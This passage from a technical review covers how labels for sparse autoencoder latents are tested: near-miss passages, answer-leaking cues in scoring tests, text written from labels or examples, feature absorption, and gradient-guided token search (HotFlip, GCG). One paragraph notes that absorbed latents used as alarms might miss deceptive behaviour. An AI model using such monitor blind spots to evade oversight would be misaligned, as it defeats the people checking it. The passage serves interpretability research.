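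The pattern with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 belongs to a latent that fires in texts about pranks and puns. Token sequences can capture that fairly well, since a handful of words account for much of the activity. The pattern with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05 belongs to a latent that fires on digits in dates, chat logs and file codes. The particular digit sequences found in 16 texts seldom recur in other texts, so the pattern misses nearly every new activation. These activations are counterexamples to the pattern, but an English label such as "digits in timestamps and codes" may still be accurate.

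Patterns are better for comparing dictionaries. Patterns for TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for ReLU autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues read this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, because keeping only the largest values on each token sets the small ones to zero. However, a latent active on nearly everything is trivial to describe, so a small dictionary with many active latents per token gets good pattern scores without being more interpretable.

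The patterns also allow a test of how much the counterexamples matter to the language model. Gao and colleagues replaced each latent's true value $a$ with a value $s$ predicted from its pattern, rebuilt the activation vector from these predictions and measured how much worse GPT-2 then predicted text. Each prediction first gets a scale

$$c = \frac{E[s\,a]}{E[s^2]},$$

which makes $c\,s$ as close to $a$ as possible on average. If $s$ is simply 1 where the pattern matches and 0 elsewhere, $c$ works out as the pattern's precision times the latent's average value on the matches where it is active. An over-broad pattern is therefore scaled down towards zero and contributes little. A pattern with low recall misses activations that the model may need. Rebuilding the activations this way preserved more of GPT-2's performance than explaining it by pairs of adjacent tokens would, and the results improved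 with larger and sparser dictionaries.

### Why labels come out too broad

Gao and colleagues adopted this method, which takes little compute, because they thought the usual simulation score depends too much on recall. The label "stop" can therefore score well for a latent that needs "don't" before the word. They argued that the problem grows with the size of the dictionary. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces a single "stop" latent with ten latents, each for a different use of the word. If all ten are still labeled "stop", the label's average precision falls from about 1 to about 0.1. But a random passage is as unlikely to contain "stop" as before, so the score hardly changes.

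The ten latents would also be indistinguishable by their labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from one latent having many meanings. A label that describes many latents can predict each of them fairly well without showing how they differ.

### Near misses

The remedy is to replace the random inactive passages with passages that resemble the activating ones but on which the latent is zero. Researchers call such passages near misses, hard negatives or close negatives. Any near miss that also fits the label is a silent match.

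An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The test uses four activating passages, two of each kind, and ten random inactive passages, none of which contains "stop". The scorer applies each label perfectly.

| Label | Accuracy with ten random passages | Accuracy with ten near misses ("bus stop", "stop sign") |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 14/14 | 4/14 |
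| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 14/14 | 14/14 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 12/14 | 12/14 |

With random passages, the test can't distinguish the broad label from the correct one, and it ranks both above the label that is slightly too narrow. A pipeline that writes several labels and keeps the one with the highest score will therefore tend to select broad labels. With near misses, the broad label ranks last. The narrow label's score is the same in both columns because its fault is an off-label activation ("won't stop"), and near misses don't test for those.

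In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) try to falsify each label using sentences that don't activate the latent but are similar to those that do. They report that this evaluation exposes biases in existing labeling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad and to overlook latents with more than one meaning. On a personal web page, Ma calls the existing methods "heavily biased toward recall".

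Ma and colleagues also change how labels are written and revised. The usual label is one free-form phrase, so any correction means rewriting all of it. Theirs is made of components, each of which can describe one of the things that activate the latent. This suits latents like the one that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles. A correction can add a component when the latent fires on text the label doesn't cover, or narrow a component that wrongly covers text on which the latent doesn't fire.

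The labels are revised iteratively through a tree search. Such a search generally branches from one draft into several revisions and develops the promising ones further, so one bad revision doesn't spoil all the later ones. Ma and colleagues report that both the structured format and the tree-based explainer improved the labels. The method is simpler than giving the label to an agent that designs its own experiments, because each revision responds to existing sentences.

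EleutherAI proposed using neighbouring latents to find passages close to the activating ones. For example, a program can take passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. If one latent responds to "stop" after "don't" and its neighbour responds to "stop" in place names, the neighbour's passages can show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for the first latent. This requires no extra model, since the program has already recorded where every latent is active.

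Decoder directions can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning, though. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, where 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activation vectors lies along a single direction. They found that this known effect of a few enormous activations distorts common measures of how much variation an autoencoder explains and which of its latents matter most to the model. In each dictionary they trained on these activations, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of those in use, jointly reconstructed that direction, and the set of latents differed between training runs. If two such latents each have a cosine of 0.5 with the dominant direction, that direction alone contributes 0.25 to the cosine between them, whatever text they respond to. A near miss drawn from such a neighbour may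 be no better than a random passage. Delisle and Tan avoid the problem during training by removing the dominant direction from the activations first and adding it back to the output.

A score on near misses is useful mainly for comparing labels tested on passages chosen the same way. Like the results of any guided search, it doesn't measure a label's precision on ordinary text. Estimating how often the latent fails to activate on text that fits its label requires a dataset filtered for the concept the label describes.

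### Test items that give the answer away

Near misses make a test harder only if the scorer has to use the label to tell them from activating passages. Chen examined whether existing tests meet that condition, using scoring runs from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionaries and their labels. The sample covered 500 random latents from one GPT-2 small autoencoder and 1,001 runs of a kind of fuzzing, nearly all with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. In each run the scorer received a label and 25 passages with marked tokens. Twenty of the passages activated the latent and five did not.

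The 20 activating passages are 17-token windows cut around the latent's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, the center. The pipeline marks every token whose value is at least 0.3 of the window's maximum, so it always marks the peak. In the five inactive passages, the marked positions are meant to be random, but the pipeline resets the random number generator each time, so it marks the same positions in every passage, and these almost never include the center.

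A rule that answers "yes" when the center token is marked, with no access to the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The model scorers, which had both, reached 0.838. The rule beat Gemini on 312 of its 500 runs and lost on 59, and it beat Llama on 437 and lost on 23.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer the version. A wrong version would change only the positions marked in the inactive passages. If those positions were truly random, the center rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the model scorers would no longer be statistically clear (the center rule was higher on 523 of 1,001 runs). That score is roughly what we would expect, because the inactive passages have an average of 3.6 marks on 17 tokens. A random draw would therefore mark the center in about a fifth of them, which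 the rule would wrongly accept.

The number of marks is a second cue. The pipeline decides how many tokens to mark in an inactive passage by counting all active tokens in the activating passages, including weakly active ones that it leaves unmarked there. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks reached 0.969.

Newer pipelines change the cue without removing it. On 27 runs for 12 latents of Gemma 2 2B, where the windows are longer and the peak can be anywhere, the center rule fell to 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981 against 0.794 for the model scorers. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks it scored 0.978. Chen also found that, for each latent, the explainer had already used ten of delphi's 50 test passages to write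 the label. The SAEBench windows are centered too, but the scorer gets them without marks, so these rules cannot be applied.

There is a simple limit on what such rules can achieve. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of marks on activating passages and $P_-$ the distribution on inactive ones. For any rule $g$ that uses only the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr),$$

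where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. If the marks follow the same distribution on both kinds of passage, TV is zero and no such rule can beat 0.5. One way to arrange this is to copy each inactive passage's marks from a random activating passage of the same latent. Chen derived this fix but didn't build a test with it.

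### How simulation rewards the wrong skill

Simulation has a related weakness, which bears on the complaint about broad labels. OpenAI's scoring sets mix the passages that most activate a neuron with random ones, so a scorer can earn part of its score by recognizing which passages are active, without knowing which words are responsible. Chen separates the two parts of the score. Let $\eta$ be the correlation between the true activations and their passage averages, $\hat\eta$ the same quantity for the scorer's predictions, $r_b$ the correlation between the true and predicted averages, and $r_w$ the correlation between what remains at each token after subtracting the averages. Then

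$$\rho = r_b\,\hat\eta\,\eta + r_w\sqrt{(1-\hat\eta^2)(1-\eta^2)}.$$

A scorer that predicts one constant value for each passage doesn't distinguish between the words in it, and can score at most $\eta$. Across 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. So a scorer that predicted each passage's exact average activity for every word in it would have beaten GPT-4. OpenAI's files list the five most activating passages first, and predicting activity on only those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 wasn't given the passages in that order, so it couldn't have used the order to predict activity.

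A label that gives only the general subject of the top passages can be too broad and still score well, because it can earn the first term of the formula even if the second contributes nothing. Reporting $r_w$ separately, as Chen recommends, would show when this happens.

### Whether the scorers used the cues

Chen tested whether the cue distorted results on 49 latents, using a commercial model called Jev that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Jev scored each label by simulation, once on Neuronpedia's centered passages and once on longer passages of ordinary web text cut at random points. Before the analysis, Chen decided to count the cue as harmful only if Jev's scores on the centered passages tracked the score of a rule that always predicts activity at the center more closely than they tracked Jev's scores on the web text.

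Latents that ranked high on the centered passages tended to rank high on the natural ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The rank correlation with the center rule was lower, at 0.51. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 latents. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in the share of inactive text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

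In the stored fuzzing runs, the presence or absence of a center mark pointed to the wrong answer for only 16 items per scorer, and the scorers rarely followed it. They accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with no center mark and rejected all five inactive passages that had one. These items are too few to settle much, and they too depend on the rebuilt marks. There is some sign that scorers are more accurate when the counting rule is, but latents that fire sharply on one token might be easier for both. Chen calls the question of the counting cue unsettled. The test for harm also had no positive control, a case with known distortion that would show whether the test could detect it.

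Chen trained a small model on these passages to predict a latent's activations from its label and a passage, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193. A small scorer trained on stored test items is therefore likely to learn mostly how the items were cut.

### Two baselines for a counterexample test

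Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and drops to that rule's level or below when the scorer gets another latent's label. Both comparisons must use the same items. On natural text cut at random points, Jev met both conditions. It scored 0.331, against 0.013 with shuffled labels and 0.015 for the best rule that always predicts activity at one fixed position. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194, against 0.019 with shuffled labels, so the standard isn't limited to one commercial product.

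The comparisons catch different faults. If a rule that ignores the label can find the answer, then the answer was available from the construction of the test, and a later scorer might use it even if the current one didn't. But researchers can only try the rules they think of, and a scorer could use an unnoticed cue in the wording of the passages. Shuffling the labels catches that, because it removes only the information about the latent and keeps the passages the same.

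Suppose a researcher cuts the activating passages around the peak but cuts the near misses at random points, and the scorer tells them apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If the scorer still gets 0.70 with shuffled labels, the label accounts for very little of that accuracy. The true label may well cover most of the near misses, with the scorer rejecting them only because they were cut differently. In that case, the test would miss what it was meant to find, which is passages that match the label but don't activate the latent.

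Shuffled labels also show how strictly a judge decides which activating passages fall outside a label. If the judge finds that 30 of 100 passages don't fit the real label and 95 don't fit a shuffled one, the 30 are worth examining. If only 40 don't fit the shuffled label, the judge is accepting most passages under a wrong label, and the true number of off-label activations could be much higher than 30. Huang and colleagues used random pairings of labels and neurons as this kind of control in their audit.

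The choice of latent that supplies the shuffled label matters. A label drawn at random from the whole dictionary usually concerns an unrelated subject, so beating it shows only that the real label has roughly the right topic. A label from a neighbouring latent is a much stricter control. If ten "stop" latents all carry the label "stop", swapping their labels leaves the score unchanged, even though a random label would have reduced it to chance.

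Neither comparison checks the dictionary itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found interpretability scores of 0.90 for trained autoencoders and 0.87 for random baselines. A label can pass every test above and describe its latent accurately even if a largely random dictionary would have supplied a latent just as interpretable.

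## Inputs that fit the label but leave the latent inactive

Near misses resemble the activating passages, but only some of them fit the label. To find text that fits the label but leaves the latent inactive, researchers can start from the label instead. They gather text that the label covers, run the language model and its autoencoder on it, and check whether the latent is active. Checking is easy, but finding text that fits the label is hard. Researchers have had a language model write such text or pick it out of a corpus. They have also asked a model for more text like the activating examples, without giving it the label.

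### Text written from the label

EleutherAI calls the simplest version generation scoring. A language model sees only the label and writes ten texts that should activate the latent, and the score is the number that do. Like the sentences Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write, these texts measure the label's precision on what the model writes. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for a GPT-2 dictionary and found that a significant fraction led to texts that left the latent inactive. It suggested that either the model was not good enough at writing the texts or the labels left out context that the latent depends on. The label "the word stop" leaves out such context, so a model given it will write about bus stops and stop signs, which fit the label but leave the latent inactive.

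A writer may also cover only part of a concept. In EleutherAI's example, the writer uses "don't stop" but never "won't stop". If the writer happens to put "don't" before "stop" every time, even the over-broad label gets a perfect score.

Later tests differ in what they count as success. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, added a control. Their writer produces five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passes if the latent's peak activation is higher on average in the first five. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used this test alongside a stricter one, which counts the share of written texts on which the latent exceeds half its maximum, a threshold also found in *SAGE* (2025). They applied both to Neuronpedia's default labels, at two layers of each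 of three models:

| Model | Texts above half the maximum | Labels that pass the five-against-five test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21% and 28% | 63% and 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% and 28% | 49% and 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% and 16% | 67% and 38% |

The table shows that text written from a typical published label seldom activates the latent strongly, but neither column gives the rate of silent matches. A text on which the latent reaches 40% of its maximum fails the stricter test, even though the latent is active. In the other test, a label can pass with four silent matches out of five, because one activating sentence is enough if the latent is at zero on all the neutral sentences.

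Narrower labels score much higher. He et al. trained a model to write labels, rewarding it when text written from a label strongly activated the latent. For one Llama latent, the first label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", which scored 0. After two rounds of training, the label described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and scored 1. The label for a Gemma latent changed from "HTML tags and their attributes", which scored 0, to one about superscript tags, which scored 1. The original labels had the right subject but covered far more text than activates the latents.

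A high score can also come from a label that lists many likely triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a longer label improves the chance that a sentence will contain at least one activating token, and these tests require only one. A label from He and colleagues, for a latent about the Dart programming language, names a library, a file, a class and two programming terms. The text written from that label puts all five in one sentence, and the latent's activation on it reached 135.5, against a recorded maximum of 80.6. This is good evidence that the latent has to do with Dart, but weaker evidence that it would activate on an ordinary passage that mentions only one of the terms.

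*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) compares a latent's activations on texts written to fit its label with its activations on random natural text. The resulting score, clarity, is 0 if the two sets of activations overlap completely and 1 if they separate perfectly. *FADE* also has a model rate how well natural passages fit the label, then checks whether the latent is more active on those that fit. One latent responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". It scored well on the natural passages, which are sampled according to how strongly they activate the latent and so would rarely be about leather belts. It scored badly on clarity because a writer asked for text about belts has no reason to use the idiom. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of latents with the same pattern in one Gemma dictionary. These latents' labels were close to the right concept but not precise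 enough for the written texts to activate the latents.

### Text picked out of a corpus

To avoid the gaps in written text, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson at Anthropic used the company's language model, Claude, to filter a corpus. Claude received a concept and a snippet of text, wrote out its reasoning and rated the concept's relevance to the snippet from 0 to 10. Ratings from different versions of Claude rarely differed by more than two points, and the researchers' spot checks supported them.

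Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for their relevance to each of four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had matched to latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study this way, which left brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. A latent counted as active if it was above zero on any token of the snippet. Even with this very lenient threshold, the three remaining latents were inactive on most of the snippets that contained their concepts, including ones that Claude rated highly relevant.

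The brain sciences latent, for instance, was inactive throughout a passage on why axons fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude rated 10. The tourist attractions latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat, which Claude rated 9. The transit example, a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, is less convincing. Claude also rated it 9, but someone who takes "transit" to mean buses and trains would not count it.

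The researchers also counted how many snippets rated 9 or above each latent in the dictionary fired on. The three chosen latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, but many others fired on more of these snippets. One fired on every tourist snippet rated 9 or above and seems to respond to accounts of the history of tourist attractions. The latent that fired on the most brain snippets seems to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, whether or not they concern the brain. So a latent can fire on more examples of a concept just because it responds to something broader.

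Some text that the chosen latents missed activated related latents. For example, the researchers found a latent that tends to fire very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences latent does not. They concluded that several latents may together represent a broad topic, though this did not explain all the clear instances that the chosen latents missed. So when a latent stays inactive on text that fits its label, other latents in the dictionary may still represent the concept.

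### Text written from the examples

Testing a latent on text written from its label also tests the label. To test the latent alone, Tian and colleagues give their writer the activating passages instead of a label and have it produce more like them. They describe this as testing sensitivity with a perfect explanation, one just precise enough to yield text that people can't distinguish from the originals. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also uses no labels, but it evaluates latents on their existing activations and writes no new text, so it doesn't test for matching inputs that leave the latent inactive.

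For each latent, Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of text and use the SAEBench recipe to choose 15 marked windows of 21 tokens. They give GPT-4.1 mini all 15 and instruct it to keep what the windows have in common and vary only what differs among them. The model writes ten new texts in a single reply, because separate requests gave less varied results. Sensitivity is the share of the ten texts that activate the latent.

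The study includes only latents that pass two filters. A latent must have at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, which removes rare latents. It must also remain active on at least 90% of its examples when they are cut to 21 tokens. Without this second filter, a latent that depends on something said 50 tokens earlier would stay inactive on every short text, even one that fit its label well.

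The main experiment used a dictionary of about a million latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders trained on its Gemma 2 models. The filters kept 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled, and most of these had high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues then looked at the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 for interpretability on the SAEBench test, which allows at most one mistake in 14 windows.

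| Sensitivity | Latents | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |

The "many" interpretable latents with poor sensitivity in the abstract are about one in 16, and ten texts per latent is a small sample. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance. Practically none would score 0.2 or less, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 that did. Eight of those scored zero, and for three of the eight Tian and colleagues suspect a flaw in the test, because the written passages opened with the words meant to activate the latent.

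That flaw affects other latents too. In about 30% of the written texts, five or fewer tokens come before the token that should activate the latent, and these texts fail more often. Most of them still activate the latent, so short openings probably account for only some of the failures.

Interpretability and sensitivity are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.24. That is unsurprising, since the SAEBench test seldom includes near misses.

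### Whether the failing texts really fit

The result depends on the written texts being good imitations of activating examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 102 texts, each beside several activating examples for a latent with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. The annotators weren't told where the texts came from, and rated each one as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated.

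| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model, latent inactive | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real activating text for the same latent | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% indistinguishable or closely related |
| Written for a different latent | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The annotators accepted the failing texts nearly as often as real activating texts, and they rejected all the texts written for other latents, so they were not accepting everything. But the samples are small. With 24 real texts, the 83% acceptance rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 95%, so the check can't rule out a moderate gap in quality. At least one of the paper's authors helped annotate, though the blinding limits how much that matters.

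They also checked that the writer was not copying activating examples. A written text and an activating example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two activating examples of the same latent and 4.3% for two written texts.

However, if all 15 examples share a trait that neither the writer nor the annotators notice, a text without that trait will look like a perfect imitation even though the latent is correctly inactive on it.

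### What happened when the writer also had the label

In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues gave the writer an automated label along with the 15 examples, and the texts became less likely to activate the latent. They don't report the size of the drop, but after reading samples they attributed it to labels that are sometimes too general and imprecise.

This is informative because the writer had the examples both times. For the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", all 15 examples would contain one of those two words, and a writer told to keep what the examples have in common would probably include one too. The label "the word stop" implies that the words before "stop" don't matter. A writer who believes it will write about bus stops, even though the examples in the same prompt are evidence against the label. An over-broad label can therefore be worse than no label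 for someone who has the examples.

It also suggests that the explainer loses some information when it writes the label. Most latents in the study had high sensitivity, which means GPT-4.1 mini could often tell from 15 examples what kind of text would activate them. An explainer working from similar examples has to reduce them to a phrase, and it can easily drop conditions such as "after 'don't'".

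He and colleagues' figures of 16% to 38% for text written from labels are not directly comparable with the sensitivities of around 0.9 that Tian and colleagues report. He and colleagues required half the maximum activation, while Tian and colleagues accepted any activation, and only Tian and colleagues removed latents that fail on short text. A fair comparison would need two sets of texts for the same latents, one written from the label and one from the examples, scored with the same threshold. If the latent were active on nine in ten texts written from the examples but only three in ten written from the label, the label would account for most of the texts that fit it but leave the latent inactive.

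### Feature absorption

Sometimes a latent stays inactive on inputs that fit its label, in ways that no reasonable label would predict. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a cause for many of these cases by studying a concept that a program can check exactly, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with several words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then looked for latents that track each letter.

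Latent 6510 in one Gemma Scope dictionary looks like a detector for words beginning with S, and it has an F1 score of 0.81 when treated as a classifier. It fires on most S words but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

To find out where the model was getting the letter from, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates S words from others. The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct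 letter. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe's, setting it to zero had no significant effect. So the latent for "short" also encoded that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces latents that stay inactive on some inputs that fit their labels. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength one whenever the word "short" appears. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both latents active with values of 1, so the penalty on that token is $2\lambda$. If the decoder column of the "short" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, that latent can reconstruct the same vector with a value of $\sqrt{2}$ while the "starts with S" latent stays inactive.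 The penalty is then about $1.41\lambda$.

For this to work, the first latent has to stay off when the word is "short". If $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ are the two directions, an encoder row equal to $d_S - d_{\text{short}}$ does it:

$$(d_S - d_{\text{short}})\cdot d_S = 1, \qquad (d_S - d_{\text{short}})\cdot(d_S + d_{\text{short}}) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The latent is then active on every S word except "short", and the reconstruction is as accurate as before, so training favors the dictionary with this exception.

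Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting where they knew the true concepts. They trained a dictionary of four latents on vectors built from four directions, one for each concept. The first concept was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the four occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all of them. When they made the second occur only alongside the first, the first latent fired on the first concept except when the second was present, and the second latent's decoder combined both directions. The dictionary still recovered the two concepts that remained independent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setup.

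A latent can stay inactive on inputs that fit its label when one concept always implies another, as "spaniel" implies "dog" and "algebra" implies "mathematics". Such hierarchies are very common in language. A "harmful requests" latent used as an alarm might miss every request about poisons if the dictionary has a separate latent for those. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using latents to track bias or deceptive behavior.

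Neither the explainer nor the usual scoring tests are likely to find these exceptions. The explainer sees only passages that activate the latent, and "short" is never the trigger in those. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Ten randomly chosen S words would all activate it 60% of the time, so even the test that Tian and colleagues use would usually give it a perfect score. A better search would test words that have their own latents, because absorption happens on those words.

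### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues' measure starts with the latents that best track a letter. There may be several if the dictionary has split the concept, for example into uppercase and lowercase L. For each word that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are off, the measure estimates how much every active latent contributes to the correct spelling. The word counts as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and that latent's decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

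"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds of published ones. The paper describes its measured rate as an underestimate, because the metric omits cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of staying off. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, since by then the model has copied the word's first letter to the position where it will answer. The SAEBench version drops the test of causal effect and measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, so it can be used at later layers.

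First letters are a convenient test case but an odd concept to care about. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the benchmark to other families of concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found absorption in autoencoders trained on visual data, both in the form described here and in a softer, continuous form. They call it a systematic obstacle to learning good hierarchies.

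### Wider dictionaries have more silent matches

Tian and colleagues measured average sensitivity across 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries of different widths, all trained on the same layer. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the proportion of written texts that fail to activate the latent roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. The decline remained when they reweighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of common and rare ones. They also found the decline in smaller dictionaries of seven designs on two models, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which researchers developed partly to avoid the problems of scaling.

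These averages cover a smaller share of the latents in wider dictionaries. Among latents with enough examples, the requirement to stay active on truncated text excluded 51% at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million. The excluded latents depend on longer context and may well be the more complicated ones. The figure of 0.85 to 0.87 therefore applies to about a fifth of the latents with enough examples in the widest dictionaries, and the study doesn't establish how reliably the rest fire. The downward trend held at every cutoff that Tian and colleagues tried.

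Absorption probably contributes to the decline. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider dictionaries, which have more room for specific latents such as the one for "short". But Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline it explains, and a latent with a few absorbed words would score only slightly lower on their test.

Labels also score lower in wider dictionaries. Puri and colleagues found that average clarity fell from 0.57 in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 latents to 0.46 in one of 65,000 for their own labels, and from 0.43 to 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. Like Gao and colleagues, they suspect that explainers miss the finer distinctions in larger dictionaries. Some of the fall could also come from less sensitive latents, since clarity depends on the latent as well as the label.

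Both Tian and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues found fewer silent matches in dictionaries that allow more active latents per token. In the first-letter experiments, however, the latents in those dictionaries also fired on more words that start with the wrong letter. The best balance was at around 25 to 50 active latents per token for layers 0 to 12 and around 50 to 100 for later layers, but no dictionary matched the linear probe.

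## Optimizing text to activate a latent

Researchers can also use the weights of the model under study to compute text that activates a latent. A latent's value is a mathematical function of the input tokens, so a program can estimate which change to a text would raise it, make that change, and repeat. The final text may be one that no corpus contains and that a language model asked for examples might not write, since it tends to write obvious ones. The idea comes from research on image models, where an optimizer adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen unit responds strongly, and the researcher then looks at the result.

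### Ranking substitutions by gradient

An optimizer can brighten a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but it can only edit text by swapping one token for another. A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 600,000 possible swaps, each of which needs its own run of the model, so testing them all for every edit would take too long. Some researchers have instead optimized the vectors that represent the tokens, which vary continuously, and then replaced each vector with that of the nearest real token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the real tokens may then activate the target only weakly.

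The methods in use today keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to decide which swaps to test. A language model begins by looking up a vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in a table with one row per token. The lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that token and zeros everywhere else. A lookup has no derivative, but a multiplication does. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the latent's value with respect to the vector at position $p$. The derivative with respect to the one-hot entry for token $v$ is then

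$$G_{p,v} = w_v \cdot g_p,$$

and the estimated effect of replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position is $G_{p,v} - G_{p,u}$. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced this estimate for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It is cheap because, as *White-to-Black* (2019) explains, one forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible swap.

When a latent is at zero, small changes to the input leave it at zero, so the search has no gradient to follow. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes the gradient of the encoder's raw output, before the activation function sets low values to zero. The raw output can rise from −2 to −1 while the latent is still inactive, so the search can measure progress before the latent activates.

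Suppose a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the search starts from "please stop". The latent's raw value at "stop" is −0.5, so it is inactive. For simplicity, suppose each token vector has only two numbers, and the gradient at the first position is (2, −1). The vector for "please" is (0.2, 0.5), so its entry is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1. The table gives the same calculation for four possible replacements, with invented numbers.

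| Replacement | Vector | Gradient entry | Estimated change | Estimated value | Value when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "}}" | (1.5, 0.2) | 2.8 | +2.9 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| "don't" | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.9 | +2.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| "won't" | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.5 | +1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| "bus" | (−0.4, 0.6) | −1.4 | −1.3 | −1.8 | not run |

The search runs the model on the three replacements with the best estimates and keeps "don't stop", which has the highest true value. The brackets had the best estimate but hardly activate the latent. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the current token, and replacing the token is a large change, so the estimate is useful for making a shortlist but not for choosing the final replacement.

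### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The simplest search built on this estimate is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, describe how it works when the target is a latent:

1. Start from a prompt, for example ten random tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get a gradient entry for every token at every position.
3. Pick a position at random, and draw replacements for it at random from the $k$ tokens with the most promising entries.
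4. Run the model on each resulting candidate and keep the one with the highest activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Cardoso and colleagues used 50 rounds, with 32 candidates per round and $k$ = 512. Because the search optimizes only for activation, the prompts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. The search also gets stuck easily. If the next improvement requires changing two tokens at once and either change alone lowers the activation, a method that changes one token at a time will never reach it.

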